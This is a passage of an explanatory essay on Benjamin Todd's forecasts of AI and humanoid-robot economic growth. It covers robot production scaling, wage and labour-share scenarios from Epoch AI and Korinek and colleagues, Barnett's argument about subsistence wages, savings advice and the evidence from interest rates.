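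Denain and Rivière are more optimistic than the commenter about how quickly suppliers could respond. Reducers don't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chip-making, and Chinese firms are already expanding. With enough demand, production could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030. American firms can refit a car plant in six to ten months, and Chinese firms can build a new plant in as little as six to nine.

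If robots suddenly become useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Going from ten million to a billion takes almost seven doublings, or five to seven years if each takes between nine months and a year. On these assumptions, Todd's billion arrives eight to ten years after demand takes off, which is about twice as long as he suggested but much less than 17 years.

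In this estimate, Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run everything, and they leave out the possibility that robots would help build more robots. Forethought tries to estimate that effect. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests that self-replicating factories would take about two years to double. Running them at night and having AI manage them could cut this to a year or less.

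Forethought also expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. If the growth rate doubles after every three, the first three doublings take three years and the next three take 18 months. Forethought thinks energy would limit the population to around 100 trillion robots. All this is speculative. For example, the five-month payback holds only while robots are scarce enough to earn what a person earns now.

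### The path Todd expects

Todd doesn't think this is about to begin. In a scenario he considers quite likely, AI progress continues but perhaps slows after 2028, as computing power gets harder to scale up. AI remains poor at long-term planning and learning on the job, but brings in enough revenue to sustain investment. Some time in the 2030s, researchers overcome the last obstacles, the algorithmic loop starts, and a fast takeoff follows later in the decade. He thinks such a loop is more likely than not to happen eventually, but he isn't sure how far it would go.

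Epoch's figures support the first part of this forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic have quadrupled their computing power each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch's example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's stock, which triples each year, and their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the stock grows only 2.5 times a year, in line with recent chip sales, they reach 80% in about three years, or around 2029. After that, their computing power can't grow faster than the industry's, and keeping up the old pace would mean more than doubling investment every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI is already accelerating economic growth dramatically. It still expects progress to continue, since chips would keep improving and companies could keep training new models with the computing power they have.

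The second part is harder to support. Nobody can predict from trends in chips or revenue when AI will learn to plan a long project, and Todd allows that the solution may need a new paradigm. He adds that, because of the delay, the takeoff might begin with many more robots already at work. Even then, the digital workforce would grow much faster than the robot workforce. In Todd's example, digital workers multiply 27-fold in a year, whereas the robot population might double.

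## What would happen to wages, the labour share and returns to capital?

Todd expects average wages to rise while AI can do only part of the economy's work, but thinks they could collapse if it can do the rest too. His 2025 article on jobs for 80,000 Hours starts with the cash machine, which spread rapidly through American banks in the 1990s. The number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened far more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades. It peaked in 2008 and has fallen since, probably because online banking removed most reasons to visit a branch.

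The bank teller case is about jobs rather than pay, and it worked out well for tellers only because banks wanted so many more branches. In farming, machines made food much cheaper, but people didn't eat proportionally more of it, so farm work shrank to a couple of percent of jobs in rich countries. Todd counts this as a success too, because the people who left farming moved into much better-paid work, but that requires other work to be available.

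### If AI did all remote work

Todd's example for the near future is an estimate by Epoch AI of what would happen if AI could do everything that a person can do from home on a computer. Epoch had GPT-4o classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labelled 34% of them as remote. The effect on GDP then depends on how well remote work can stand in for work done in person. Epoch uses the formula

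Y = A [αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is remote labour, N is in-person labour and α is 0.34. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Epoch tries 0.5, a value that economists use for food and other goods, and 10, which is closer to what it infers from the pandemic, when about a third of American workers moved home and GDP fell by only 9%. It also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers find in-person jobs. GDP roughly doubles in the first case and grows more than tenfold in the second.

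Todd infers that wages for in-person work would probably rise two to ten times as well, but in Epoch's formula wages don't rise in step with output. The wage for in-person work rises with output per in-person worker, raised to the power of one over the elasticity. In the pessimistic case, output per in-person worker goes up by half and the wage rises to about 2.3 times its old level. In the optimistic case, a tenfold rise in GDP increases the wage by only about 23%. Wages rise more in the pessimistic case because the bottlenecks that hold back growth also push up wages. If digital workers can easily stand in for nurses and builders, the economy grows enormously, but employers have little reason to pay nurses and builders more.

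### The last 1%

In Epoch AI's GATE simulation, wages rise about tenfold and then crash in the late 2030s, when AI takes over the last tasks that need people. The crash follows from Epoch's assumption that AI will eventually be able to do every task. The rise depends on displaced workers finding other work. The GATE paper covers only two extremes, one where they all move smoothly to the remaining tasks and one where they never work again. Most animators who had to retrain as electricians would fall somewhere in between.

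If people stay necessary for just 1% of tasks, Todd reports, wages in the same simulation keep rising indefinitely.

To see why the last bit of human work matters so much, suppose making a chair takes 100 one-minute tasks, so one person makes a chair in 100 minutes. If machines do 98 of the tasks for almost nothing, the person finishes a chair every two minutes. Automating one more task cuts that to one minute, which doubles the person's output. As long as people want the extra chairs and the machines stay cheap, most of the value goes to the worker, because nobody can make a chair without one. But once a machine can do the last task for 80 cents an hour, no employer has to pay a person more than that for the same work.

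The last 1% therefore has to be work that machines can't do at any price, or that customers refuse to accept from them. Todd is cautious about how much work of the second kind there will be. He notes that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding, but most play a recording because it's much cheaper. There also has to be enough of this work for everybody, and not everyone can be an artist.

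### Pay can rise while labour's share falls

The average wage and the labour share can move in opposite directions. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 and the labour share falls from 60% to 20%. Total pay more than triples, from 60 to 200, while capital owners' income grows twentyfold, from 40 to 800. Total pay would fall only if the labour share dropped below 6%.

Todd writes mostly about wages. He says wealth is likely to become more concentrated, but his case doesn't rest on any forecast of the labour share.

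Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do calculate the labour share in their Anthropic Institute paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, total pay hardly changes. The whole gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher.

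| In 2030, compared with no AI | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario fits Todd's account of the first stage quite well. He guessed that pay in jobs that need someone physically present would roughly keep pace with GDP until robots catch up, and that is almost exactly what happens in the model. But cognitive workers as a group, counting the unemployed, earn 31% less than they would have without AI, a large loss that isn't visible in the average.

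Even the rise in the average wage depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% increase in the price of renting capital. If it grows by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9% lower than without AI, because workers have lost tasks to machines and the machines are still scarce and expensive. If savers supply as much capital as anyone wants at the old price, the average wage ends up 30% higher. So slow expansion of chip and robot factories would hurt workers as well as growth.

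AI that is only slightly better than people is a particular danger to workers. Suppose a call centre pays £1 million a year in wages and replaces its staff with software that costs £980,000. The staff lose £1 million, while the economy gains £20,000. If the software costs £50,000 instead, the staff lose the same amount, but £950,000 is now available for lower prices and other spending, some of which pays for other people's work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the first kind "so-so" automation, and the economist Benjamin Jones also considers mediocre automation the bad case for workers. As long as people have other tasks to move to, more capable AI may be better for them.

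The American labour share doesn't yet show which path the economy is on. Korinek and colleagues put it at about 60% in 2026. In their substantial scenario, it drops four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Chatbots can't have caused that earlier fall, since ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, and they think this is consistent both with AI never mattering much and with the early part of something extreme.

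### If machines can do everything

Todd thinks wages might fall below what a person needs to live on once machines can do every task, but he gives no probability. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett puts the chance at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett also wrote Epoch's optimistic estimate for remote work. The two views are compatible because GDP can grow rapidly even if wages collapse.

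His argument starts from diminishing returns. In the standard production function with an exponent of one third on capital, the wage is proportional to A(K/L)^(1/3). If digital workers multiply the labour force a thousandfold while the number of factories and roads stays the same, wages fall by 90%. If factories and roads also multiply a thousandfold, wages return to their original level, and better technology would push them higher. Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years after AI can do every job.

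Todd doesn't think wages can stay high indefinitely, because the supply of land is fixed. If land accounts for 5% of income, multiplying both workers and capital by a thousand lowers wages by 29%, and technology has to improve by about 40% to make up for it. Technology could plausibly improve that much, but it can't improve forever (even 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years). Once it stops, every further expansion of the AI workforce pushes wages down. If all workers were human, wages would stop falling at subsistence, because below that level the population shrinks. AI workers could push wages lower, down to the cost of running an AI, which may be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

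Economists sometimes answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task where they give up less than the machines would by doing it. Barnett agrees that this guarantees people a job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to buy food.

Restrepo reaches a less bleak version of the same result, in which wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. That could be a good wage for a while. If chips are so scarce that an hour of their time costs $200, a person who does the same work in an hour would also earn $200. The wage falls as chips become plentiful, which Todd expects the chip loop to cause. In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that wages can rise or fall, so theory alone can't settle whether wages will collapse.

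Barnett stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare. People could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity, so it matters who owns the capital.

### Why Todd advises saving

In his December 2024 post on preparing for AGI, Todd recommends building substantial savings as a buffer against a collapse in wages. He also suggests investments chosen to benefit from an AI boom, long-term fixed-rate debt, and citizenship of a country likely to control much of the new wealth, such as the United States.

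In his 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Todd argued that saving is still worthwhile, despite the view that AI will bring either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If advanced AI comes late, anyone who has spent their savings will have no pension, and spending 20% more for five years buys little more than an extra holiday. He also thinks capital will be scarce while companies race to build chips and robots, so savings might grow a hundredfold. And there may be new things worth buying, such as extra years of healthy life.

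The size of the return to capital is very uncertain. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the net return rises only from 6.5% to 8.3% a year, because new capital is continually added and competes with the old. At 8.3%, savings take 58 years to grow a hundredfold. Korinek and colleagues warn that their model omits a link between growth and returns that could make the figure much higher. When they make capital slower to expand, the return reaches 10.3%, and this is the same case in which average wages fall. That is a good argument for Todd's advice, because savings would then act as insurance, earning most when wages do worst, though the advice helps only people who earn enough to save.

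### Who would buy everything?

A common objection to Todd's scenario is that mass unemployment would leave nobody to buy what the robots make. In his 2026 essay, Todd replies that wages would boom at first. He adds that more than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000 and "would quickly become multimillionaires", and that governments already tax about 25% of GDP and redistribute most of it.

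"Quickly" is an exaggeration, at least for people with about $100,000, whose assets would have to rise twentyfold to reach $2 million. That takes 38 years at the 8.3% return, or 11 years if wealth grows with the economy at 30% a year. In GATE's default run, GDP takes about 14 years to reach twenty times its starting size.

But people don't need to be multimillionaires to keep spending. In the robot model behind Todd's 30% growth figure, people save about a fifth of their income, so the economy can grow that fast only if $100 of capital produces about $150 of output a year. Nearly all of this output goes to the owners of the capital. Someone with $100,000 in robots and factories would earn about $150,000 a year, and could spend $120,000 of it while their wealth still grew as fast as the economy. Companies would also be spending heavily on new robots and factories, so total demand holds up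 easily in this model.

Almost half of Americans are below Todd's threshold, and those above it don't benefit in this way if most of their wealth is the house they live in. For both groups, Todd's answer depends on taxes. If GDP rises tenfold and governments still collect 25% of it, they would have two and a half times today's GDP to spend. But some of today's revenue comes from taxing wages, so to keep collecting that share as wages shrink, governments would have to tax capital much more heavily.

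Todd expects voters to insist on this unless the government is authoritarian or one company gains overwhelming power first. Korinek and colleagues are less confident, pointing out that when Chinese imports displaced American factory workers, compensation mostly didn't happen by itself. In their extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would fully compensate cognitive workers and leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

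### What interest rates show

If investors expected explosive growth, long-term interest rates should already be high. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, the economist Basil Halperin explains an argument he developed with Trevor Chow and Zach Mazlish. People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. The same is true of people who expect AI to kill everyone, because they have no reason to save either. The textbook version is

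real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1 and impatience adds 1 percentage point, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

The same is true of long-term fixed-rate debt. Someone who borrows for 30 years at 5% still pays 5% after the rate on new loans has risen to 10%, and can invest the money at the higher return. The lender loses correspondingly. An inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment in 30 years falls in value by 58% if the market rate rises from 2% to 5%, so long-term bonds are a poor investment for anyone who agrees with Todd. If the boom never comes, the borrower still has to repay the loan.

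Market rates are nowhere near 31%. Long-term real rates were negative in 2020 and 2021 and rose by two to three percentage points over the next four years, but Halperin thinks this was probably mainly because central banks were fighting inflation. On average, investment banks and consultancies had barely changed their ten-year growth forecasts. Nvidia's share price had risen about tenfold, which suggests investors expected AI to make some companies very rich without transforming the whole economy. Todd concedes that financial markets don't seem to be pricing in faster growth.

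This evidence counts against Todd less than it first appears to. Halperin notes that markets are worse at pricing events far in the future, because anyone who bets on them must tie up money for years. The mere possibility of such events also has only a small effect on rates. Suppose investors see a 25% chance that within 30 years they will be dead, or so rich that a bond's repayment is worth almost nothing to them. They will pay about 25% less for a 30-year bond, which adds only one percentage point to its annual rate. The 30-year real rate did rise by about a point in the years after January 2023, but a change that small could easily have had other causes. Current rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but we can't tell from them whether investors have dismissed it or give it a 25% chance.
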